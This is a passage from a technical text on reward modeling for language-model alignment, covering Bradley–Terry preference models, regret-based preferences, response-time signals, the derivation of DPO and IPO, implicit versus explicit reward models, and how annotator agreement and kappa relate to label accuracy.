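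When annotators make only one choice per pair and don't rate its strength, a reward model has to learn strength by generalizing across similar pairs, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*. For example, suppose a network can detect only whether a response cites a source. If annotators choose the response with a citation in 73 of 100 different pairs where only one response has one, the network learns that a citation is worth 1 point.

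But perhaps the citation supported the answer in 73 pairs and contradicted it in the other 27, and every annotator felt strongly. The network would still learn only a mild preference for citations and apply it to all 100 pairs. A network that could check the citations would learn much larger reward gaps from the same data. The strength of preference that a reward model learns therefore depends partly on which differences it can detect.

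### What the formula assumes about people

Reading inconsistency as size requires an assumption about the person choosing: people usually pick the better option, and do so more often when the difference is larger. AI researchers often call this Boltzmann rationality, and economists and psychologists know it as the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Written with a number β for how sharply the person discriminates, it is

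P(A beats B) = σ( β × ( r(A) − r(B) ) ).

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person's chance of choosing the option with the higher reward approaches 100%. The data determine only the product of β and the reward gap. A gap of 2 with β = 0.5 and a gap of 0.5 with β = 2 both give a 73% chance of choosing the better option, so a careless annotator facing a large difference produces the same data as a careful annotator facing a small one.

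Sun and colleagues calculate that if the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve, the share of correct labels in a dataset depends only on β times the spread of the curve. Doubling the spread therefore raises this share as much as doubling the annotators' β. About 67% of labels are correct when the product is 1, and about 78% when it is 2.

If β were the same for everyone and every pair, the ambiguity would affect only the overall scale. It does more harm when β varies. If annotators are careless about programming questions and careful about cooking, the gaps between programming answers will look too small. (Estimating each annotator's carelessness is a matter for a later section.)

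People can also choose consistently because a difference is obvious, even if it is unimportant. Suppose two medical answers are identical except that one misspells a word. Nearly everyone will choose the correctly spelled one. If one answer instead gives a dangerous dose, annotators without medical training may split evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula would then assign a large reward gap to the spelling mistake and none to the dangerous dose.

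### Summed reward or regret

When people judge behaviour that unfolds over many steps, there is a further question about what they compare. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers after them, assumed that people compare the total reward collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. In a task without chance events,

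regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total still possible from the end).

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split in preferences. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

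Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination, a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep, and small penalties for roads and obstacles. They then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate both quantities for every path.

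The average loss on held-out choices was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices participants actually made. Regret predicted choices better than summed reward, but much of what people chose remained unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, participants still tended to favour the path that ended in a better position, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

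The choice of model also affects the learned reward. Adding 2 points to every step would turn the penalty of 1 into a gain of 1. Under the summed-reward model, comparisons between clips of equal length can't rule out this change, because it doesn't affect the difference in their summed reward. But an agent that gains a point per step will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues found that the summed-reward model performed catastrophically in such tasks until they added a workaround. With the workaround and plenty of human data, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with smaller training sets the regret model did so more often.

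*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by summed reward. The number fitted to each step then measures how much worse that step is than the best one available, so it is zero for every optimal step, regardless of the reward it earns.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to fit the preference model rather than changing the model. They used similar games and compared each group with a control group.

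| What the researchers did | People per group | Choices closer to summed reward? | Choices closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity for each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the quantity requires knowing the true reward, so only the other methods are practical. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. They also note that the control group in that experiment already judged more by regret than by summed reward, which left less room for change. The reworded questions, which replaced "Which path do you prefer?", were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

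A closer fit did not always produce a better reward. People taught to use summed reward followed it more closely, but rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of summed reward. Most of the groups were also very small. With language models, the researchers note that a response usually counts as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the two preference models. The difference would matter if annotators compared parts of a long conversation or of an agent's work.

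### Response times and other signals

How long a person takes to choose can help distinguish a close call from a careless choice. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers, one for each option. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in reward, and the barriers are farther away for a more cautious person. Ignoring the response times reduces the model exactly to Bradley–Terry.

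With barriers at a distance a on either side and a reward difference d, the probability of choosing the better option is σ(2ad), and the average time is (a/d) × tanh(ad), where tanh is another S-shaped curve. A hasty person with a = 1 facing a difference of 1 chooses the better option 88% of the time. A cautious person with a = 2 facing a difference of 0.5 does too, but takes four times as long on average. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments not designed to study response time often have time stamps from which researchers can recover it.

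Real response times also reflect reading speed, the length of the texts and interruptions. ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within groups where the times are comparable, such as choices by the same annotator. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps between the winner's and loser's scores. It also adds an artificial entry with a gap of 0 at the bottom of the ranking, which pushes every winner's score above the loser's.

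The training loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks, each with probability proportional to e raised to the item's score. Here the items are comparisons and their scores are the gaps. Suppose the annotator made one choice quickly and another slowly. If the reward model gives the quick choice a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the probability of the ranking is

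e² / (e² + e + 1) × e / (e + 1) = 49%.

Swapping the gaps gives 22%, so training favours the first arrangement. If a group has only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix records that have a strength signal with records that don't.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated choices, in which each group of comparisons had its own typical speed. It matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61% to 83% as much data. It also recovered the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards better, which the researchers could check because they knew the true rewards.

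They then used MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair, to test three signals of preference strength. Ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched the Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" gained 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time performed poorly, perhaps because MultiPref's annotators also spent time recording strength, categories and reasons.

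The signal that the method is named after has worked in simulation but not yet on real text. Agreement between annotators did work on real text, but it requires several annotators per pair and is another form of the inconsistency that Bradley–Terry already uses. The gains on MultiPref are in choosing the right response. They don't show directly that the learned gaps between responses are the right size, since nobody knows the true gaps for real responses.

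Kaufmann and colleagues also trained agents in four simulated control tasks, using the true difference in reward as the signal. The agents generally did better with ResponseRank, but with five runs per setting the differences were often within the margin of error.

### Who needs the sizes

A selector that picks the highest-scoring response doesn't need the sizes of the differences between scores. It picks the same response whether the scores are 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 2 and 1. Sun and colleagues say it needs order consistency, which means that the learned reward ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward. They argue that a developer can aim for this directly, without estimating the probability of each preference.

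To test this, they trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response had won or lost, without showing it the other response, and used its output as the score. They compared this with Bradley–Terry training by using each method's scores to pick the best of 500 responses. An existing reward model supplied both the simulated annotators' choices and the final scores. With 40,000 comparisons, Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier was more robust as errors increased. Since the simulated annotators followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, the results don't show how either method performs when people deviate from it.

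When a selector picks the wrong response, the reward lost still depends on the true difference in reward between the responses. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the average reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks first. Without further assumptions, the bound grows with the cube root of the squared error in the learned reward. If the best response is nearly always a clear favourite, the bound is almost proportional to the squared error. Ignoring constant factors, a squared error of 0.001 then gives a bound of about 0.001 instead of 0.1.

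Reinforcement learning does need the sizes of rewards, because it maximizes their average. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with equal chances of a win and a loss worth −10. The risky action is better if a win is worth 11, because it averages 0.5, but worse if a win is worth 9, because it averages −0.5. Error-free comparisons of the three outcomes would be the same in both cases. The same problem arises for a language model if one style of answering is reliably adequate and another is sometimes excellent and sometimes wrong.

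The penalty for moving away from the starting model also makes sizes matter. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(reward / τ).

Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and τ is 0.5. A gap of 1 gives the better response a probability of 88%, while a gap of 3 gives it 99.8%. With an infinite gap, the worse response has zero probability however strong the penalty is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen with reward models in practice because regularization keeps their gaps finite.

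Averaging preferences across people also requires knowing how strong each preference is, measured on a common scale. If two people slightly prefer A and a third strongly prefers B, the majority favours A but the average may favour B. A later section covers this conflict.

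## The reward implied by a language model's own probabilities

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty turns a reward into a policy. It can also be rearranged to calculate the reward for which a given policy is best, given the model that policy started from. This reward is called the policy's implicit reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this rearrangement to derive DPO.

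### Deriving DPO

For each prompt x, reinforcement learning with a penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

(average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model and τ is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is an average of log(π / π_ref), so the two terms combine into

τ × log Z(x) − τ × KL(π, π*), where π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

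Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(r(x, y)/τ) over every possible response, which makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + τ log Z(x).

No one can calculate Z(x) exactly for a language model, because that would mean summing over every possible text. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The last term therefore cancels:

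P(A beats B) = σ( τ log( π*(A) / π_ref(A) ) − τ log( π*(B) / π_ref(B) ) ).

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and τ = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gave the better response a probability of 88%. Calculating the gap from the probabilities gives 0.5 × log(0.88/0.50) − 0.5 × log(0.12/0.50), or about 1, the original gap.

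Each training step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, although the winner's probability can still fall if the loser's falls further. As with a reward model, the step is larger when the loser currently scores higher. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method without this weighting, but the language model stopped producing coherent text, and one of its summaries was little more than the word "when" repeated.

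Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) proves that writing the reward in this form loses no information that comparisons could reveal, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, DPO selects the one for which Z(x) = 1. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 determines the constant, so the constant gives no information about how annotators would compare answers to different prompts.

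In the DPO paper's experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from reinforcement learning. These figures measure how well the model writes, not how well its implicit reward ranks other responses.

### Scoring two responses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the reference model and the trained model give two responses these values, with τ = 0.1:

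| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the reference model | −80 | −60 |
| Log probability under the trained model | −74 | −63 |
| Change | +6 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The gap of 0.9 predicts that 71% of annotators would prefer A, so a selector using the implicit reward picks A. When generating text, the same model would still be about 60,000 times more likely to produce B than A, because B was much more probable at the start.

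*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats cases like this as evidence of a flaw in the derivation. It argues that DPO tacitly relies on the best policy giving the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected one. The algebra above holds without that assumption because it uses only changes in probability. The criticism does apply to the expectation that a model trained with DPO will write mostly what people prefer.

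*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a policy is always the best one for its own implicit reward, provided it never produces text to which the reference model assigns zero probability. Any language model with a reference model can therefore act as a selector, but its scores may be unrelated to human preferences. A model fine-tuned on legal contracts, for example, would give high scores to text that reads like a contract. Training on human comparisons connects the scores to people's choices.

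### When the choices are nearly unanimous

When every rater prefers the same response in a pair, the implied reward gap is infinite, and no penalty can offset it. Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem because its reward model assigns finite gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO skips the reward model and so loses this protection. Unless developers stop training early, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

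They demonstrated the problem with three options and one comparison per pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. For every value of τ they tried, DPO learned to always choose A. They also warned that DPO can push an option's probability to zero if it has never won. In a dataset where each response appears in only one comparison, half the responses have never won.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the average probability of winning instead of the log odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. For each record, the loss is

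( h − 1/(2τ) )², where h = log( π(winner) / π_ref(winner) ) − log( π(loser) / π_ref(loser) ).

Since the gap in implicit reward is τ × h, each record sets a target gap of 0.5. If there are only two responses and a share p of annotators choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is p − 0.5.

| Share choosing A | Gap fitted by DPO | Gap fitted by IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
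| 95% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

If responses A and B both start at 50% and every vote goes to A, IPO gives A a probability of 62% when τ is 1 and 99.3% when τ is 0.1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small problems with three or four options, not on language models. IPO also doesn't guarantee that the model will write the better response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target is the reference model's own log ratio between the two responses plus a fixed margin. In the example with A and B, the reference log ratio is −20 and the margin is 5, so a model that met the target exactly would still write B far more often. (Variants of DPO designed for wrong labels come in a later section.)

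### The same model with a scoring layer

An ordinary reward model can start from the same language model, use the same comparisons and minimize the same loss, differing only in how it produces the score. A language model first turns a text into a hidden representation, which is a long list of numbers, and then converts that list into probabilities for the next token. An ordinary reward model, which researchers call explicit, replaces the second step with a scoring layer that takes a weighted sum of the numbers for the whole prompt and response. An implicit reward model keeps the second step and adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens.

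In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues gave early evidence that this small difference matters. They trained both designs on one of three datasets, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The scoring layer was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on new pairs from the training dataset, but it was the more accurate design over 90% of the time on pairs from five other datasets. Across the five training and test setups, the implicit reward's accuracy on unfamiliar data was 3% lower on average, and up to 7% lower.

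The gap also affected training. Lin and colleagues took a model already trained with DPO and trained it for two more rounds, using one of the two rewards to label its new responses. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the scoring layer but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. This experiment used a single small model, Gemma-2B.

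### Checking without being able to write

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) refutes one explanation for the gap, that the implicit reward is harder to learn. The argument is that raising a response's score also makes the model more likely to write it, and writing a good answer is often harder than recognizing one.

Suppose a task has correct and incorrect responses. Multiplying the probability of every correct response by e^(δ/τ), then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, gives each correct response an implicit reward exactly δ higher than any incorrect one. The implicit reward then ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, but the model may still almost never write a correct one. For example, if the correct responses start with a total probability of one in a trillion, δ is 1 and τ is 0.1, their total probability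 rises to only about one in 45 million.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is widely believed to be much harder in general. Each prompt described a network of ten points, with a valid route as the winning response and an invalid ordering of the same points as the losing one. They trained both designs on 1,000 such comparisons, starting from Pythia-1B, a small language model.

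| | Scoring layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes generated | (cannot generate) | 0 |

The implicit reward did slightly better at checking routes, although its model produced no valid routes when the researchers sampled one answer per prompt. Results were similar with other network sizes and training settings. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of writing responses may still help explain why models trained with DPO sometimes write worse than those trained with reinforcement learning. But it doesn't explain why the DPO models' implicit rewards rank responses less accurately.

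### Scores that depend on wording

Razin and colleagues then asked how one training step on a winner and a loser changes the score of some other response. They simplified the problem by holding the hidden representations fixed. With a scoring layer, the change is proportional to

h(other) · ( h(winner) − h(loser) ),

where h is the hidden representation and the dot stands for a product that is larger when two lists of numbers are more closely aligned. The other response gains if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. Hidden representations capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner should gain too.

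The change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the other response and one from the winner or loser. Each pair contributes the similarity of the texts before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient. For pairs with a token from the winner, the coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same. It can be negative if they differ, especially if either could plausibly have appeared in the other's place.

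Suppose that at one point in a response the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "certainly" 40% and a third word 10%. If the winner has "yes" there, the coefficient is 0.42 for another response with "yes" and −0.48 for one with "certainly". The second coefficient is negative because the probabilities at each point must add up to 1, so making one word more likely makes other words less likely, including ones that mean the same thing.

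In the simplest case, where every response is a single token, they prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens missing from the training data stays at 50% however long training lasts. A scoring layer can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones.

Razin and colleagues also tested longer responses. They used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and trained it to prefer agreement. The preferred responses were sentences such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones were sentences such as "My judgement: no". The scoring layer and the implicit reward both ranked these pairs perfectly. When the wording changed to "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the scoring layer was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would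 have been right 50% of the time, so training had made the implicit reward favor the paraphrased disagreements.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The main experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset. Razin and colleagues trained every part of each model, including the hidden representations, and both designs fitted more than 99% of the training pairs. They then used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses and translate them into French and Spanish, and also tested the models on mathematics and programming.

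| Test pairs | Scoring layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Programming (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The implicit reward did worse on all four versions of UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues explain all four results the same way. They argue that even in the original test set, the responses have similar content to the training responses but use different words. On the new subjects, the implicit reward averaged 72.0% and the scoring layer 62.1%. Most of that lead came from one mathematics test, on which the scoring layer did little better than guessing. The two designs tied on the other mathematics test.

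In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both designs on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH. Both scored about 97% on new pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, the scoring layer reached 98.8% but the implicit reward only 51.5%, well below the 73.7% it had reached after training on general instructions. They suggest that wording is only one of several influences, and do not explain why implicit rewards can do better on new subjects.

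These results differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on familiar data and a consistent disadvantage for the implicit reward on other data. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. Lin and colleagues tested transfer between datasets of conversations, instructions and summaries, where the wording may change more than the task. They left programming and reasoning for later work.

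Razin and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. The gap remained when they applied the scoring layer to the average of the response's hidden representations instead of the last one, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward. A third design, which asks the language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, performed much like the scoring layer, with 66.7% on the paraphrased pairs.

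A scoring layer has another advantage for reinforcement learning, which earlier work by Razin and colleagues found is easier when the gaps between rewards are larger. After adjusting for scale, the average gap between the rewards for two UltraFeedback responses was about 25% larger with a scoring layer than with the implicit reward.

*RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, found the same ordering in two finished models built on the same language model. Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the DPO version in three ways: choosing between two responses, picking the best of several, and ranking consistently. Scoring layers are far from reliable, though. The strongest model in the test picked the best of four responses only about 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. (A later section covers what happens when a selector chooses from many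 more candidates.)

Researchers continue to use implicit rewards partly because these rewards can score parts of a response. The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so each token or step of a solution can have its own score. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how this provides feedback on individual steps when the training labels record only whether the whole response was correct. Such labels cost less to collect than the step-by-step labels or pairwise datasets that explicit step-scoring models rely on.

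## Agreement between annotators and consistency within one

A reward model's accuracy on test pairs is the share of recorded choices it predicts correctly, so the figure means little unless those choices are reliable. Researchers usually check this by measuring how often annotators agree. Agreement is easy to measure, but annotators can agree and still be wrong. The agreement rate also depends on how researchers treat ties and which pairs they keep.

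### Four measures of reliability

Agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators make the same choice. Kappa adjusts agreement for matches expected by chance. Consistency is how often one annotator gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Accuracy is how often an annotator's choice matches an independently established answer, such as a checked calculation.

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of medical answers, and in each pair only one answer gives a safe dose. Neither annotator knows any medicine, so both always pick the longer answer. They agree on every pair, which gives them a perfect kappa of 1, and they would make the same choices next month. But if the longer answer is the safe one in only 40 pairs, their accuracy is 40%. A milder version of this problem occurred in Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links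 that didn't work. Bai and colleagues did not expect the crowdworkers to check many facts.

Accuracy is hard to measure for open-ended text, but in a simulated task researchers can compare people's choices with the programmed reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) did this for two datasets in which a simulated robot hand handles a pen. The human choices contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, more often than random choices would. The people may have been judging something other than the programmed reward, so this doesn't prove they were careless.

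Consistency requires asking the same person twice, which few projects do. In the study of people's own ChatGPT queries, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. (The next section looks at repeated questions and at why people disagree.)

### Correcting for chance

The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

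Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each answered at random but still gave each answer as often as they actually did. If both choose A and B equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.46. This correction helps when comparing tasks with different numbers of options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which researchers picked the best of four texts and agreed about 60% of the time. If the four options are equally popular, chance agreement is 25% and kappa is 0.47, about the same as for 73% agreement on pairs.

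Kappa can also be very low when agreement is high. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI models use stored preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. On another question, where the two answers were about equally common, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. One rejection is too few to tell whether the annotators would agree on which pairs to reject, so the kappa of 0 doesn't mean that they were bad at the task.

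*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, has a less extreme case. Annotators agreed 78.1% of the time on which response they preferred, with a kappa of 0.606. They agreed almost as often, 75.8% of the time, on whether a response left out something it needed, but kappa was only 0.120. They marked 16.5% of responses as leaving something out, and two people marking responses at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time.

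*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends chance-corrected measures instead of percentage agreement: Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for three or more who all see every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some don't see every item. When annotators choose between two responses shown in random order, percentage agreement and kappa carry nearly the same information. In other cases, it is safer to report both.

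### Published agreement rates

The most frequently quoted figures are outdated because they come from 2020 to 2023 and concern much weaker models than today's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared summaries of Reddit posts, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, judge answers to 80 questions.

Newer datasets cover harder or more personal judgements. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared long research reports. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests emotional intelligence in conversation, and *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked which of two systems a particular user would find more satisfying. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added preference choices to the existing ratings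 in HelpSteer2.

| Source | Whose choices | Agreement | Kappa | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020, history) | Annotators and researchers | 77% | – | Left out |
| Same | Researchers with each other | 73% | – | Left out |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022, history) | Training annotators with each other | 72.6% | – | Unclear |
| Same | Annotators who supplied no training data, with each other | 77.3% | – | Unclear |
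| HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues (2022, history) | Crowdworkers and researchers | about 63% | – | No ties; weakest preferences dropped |
| MT-Bench (2023, history) | Experts with each other, first turn | 63% / 81% | – | Counted / left out |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 3–5 annotators per pair, before filtering | – | 0.489 (weighted) | No tie option |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues (2025) | The three closest of 3–5 annotators | – | 0.890 (weighted) | No tie option |
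| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* (2026) | Three experts per pair | 71.4% | 0.428 | Unclear |
| *PrivacyAlign* (2026) | Annotators with each other | 78.1% | 0.606 | Unclear |
| *AttuneBench* (2026) | Three annotators with each other | 57.6% | −0.02 to 0.23 | Winner only |
| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* (2026) | Two annotators per pair | 47.4% / 65.1% | 0.189 / 0.304 | Counted / left out |

The 63% agreement for HH-RLHF is between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, not among the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were judging replies in conversations they had started, which may explain part of the disagreement.

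The same people judging the same answers could reasonably produce quite different agreement rates, depending on how ties are handled. In MT-Bench, experts agreed 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third answer and 81% without ties, but leaving them out reduced the number of votes from 721 to 479. If the experts had been forced to choose and had picked at random for the excluded votes, agreement would have been about 71%.

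The kappas for the two HelpSteer datasets use quadratic weights, which penalize a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more than one between "slightly better" and "slightly worse". They also depend heavily on filtering. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the developers kept the three most similar choices for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, which raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping another 22% of pairs, whose average preference was near zero, raised it to 0.878. The choices for HelpSteer3-Preference were filtered similarly, but its kappa of 0.890 still includes pairs with an average near zero. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high agreement.

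Filtering like this may well produce better training data, but the resulting kappa no longer measures how well annotators agree. If five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three must make the same choice, so keeping only the three who agree most would give 100% agreement.

Agreement also depends on how different the responses are. For the Reddit summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but those judgements were no longer independent.

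### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement can be converted into accuracy under strong assumptions. Suppose every pair has one truly better response, and two annotators each choose it with probability q, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)², and therefore q = ( 1 + √(2 × agreement − 1) ) / 2.

| Agreement | Disagreement | Accuracy of each annotator | Flip rate |
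|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 72.4% | 27.6% |
| 63% | 37% | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| 73% | 27% | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 88.7% | 11.3% |

The flip rate, the chance that a recorded choice is the reverse of the true one, is much lower than the disagreement rate because an error by just one of two annotators makes them disagree. Writers on preference data often quote "noise rates" of 20–40%, which match the disagreement rates implied by typical agreement figures. *TaP* (2025), for example, reports human agreement close to 80% and compares it with a range of 60–75%. Under the assumptions above, disagreement of 20–40% means that only 11–28% of labels are wrong. If a researcher mistakes 27% disagreement for the flip rate and reverses 27% of labels in a simulation, the simulated annotators would agree only 61% of the time.

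The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful for HH-RLHF, because researchers and crowdworkers are different groups. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right 66% of the time, not 75.5%.

Annotators' errors may not be independent. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI judges agreed with each other about 80% of the time but with people only about 70%. The AI judges could be more accurate than the people, or they could be making the same mistakes as each other. All three favoured whichever response came second, a shared bias that raises their agreement without making them more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time, while people chose it almost exactly half the time.

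The summarization data offer a partial check on the formula. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and with researchers 72% of the time on pairs that several annotators had judged. Taking the majority of three annotators' choices raised agreement with the researchers to 77%. If everyone were right 83% of the time and erred independently, the formula would predict 78% agreement between the majority and the researchers.

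The fit doesn't show that each pair has one truly better response, though. Suppose that on every pair, 83% of people sincerely prefer one response and 17% the other. Agreement and the effect of majority voting would be the same, but nobody would have made a mistake, and the supposed flip rate would be the size of the minority. Such differences in taste may be common. Zhang and colleagues found that on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

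### The limit on measured accuracy

Disagreement also limits how well any selector can predict people's choices on new pairs. If 84% of people prefer A, a selector that always picks A will match a randomly chosen annotator 84% of the time, and no selector can do better. Researchers often treat the agreement rate itself as this limit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound and concludes that a model with 65.68% accuracy has closed most of the gap.

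But agreement is the lowest value the limit can have, provided the annotators come from one population and judge independently. An agreement rate of 73% could arise in two very different ways:

- Every pair splits people 84 to 16. The best selector then matches 84% of choices.
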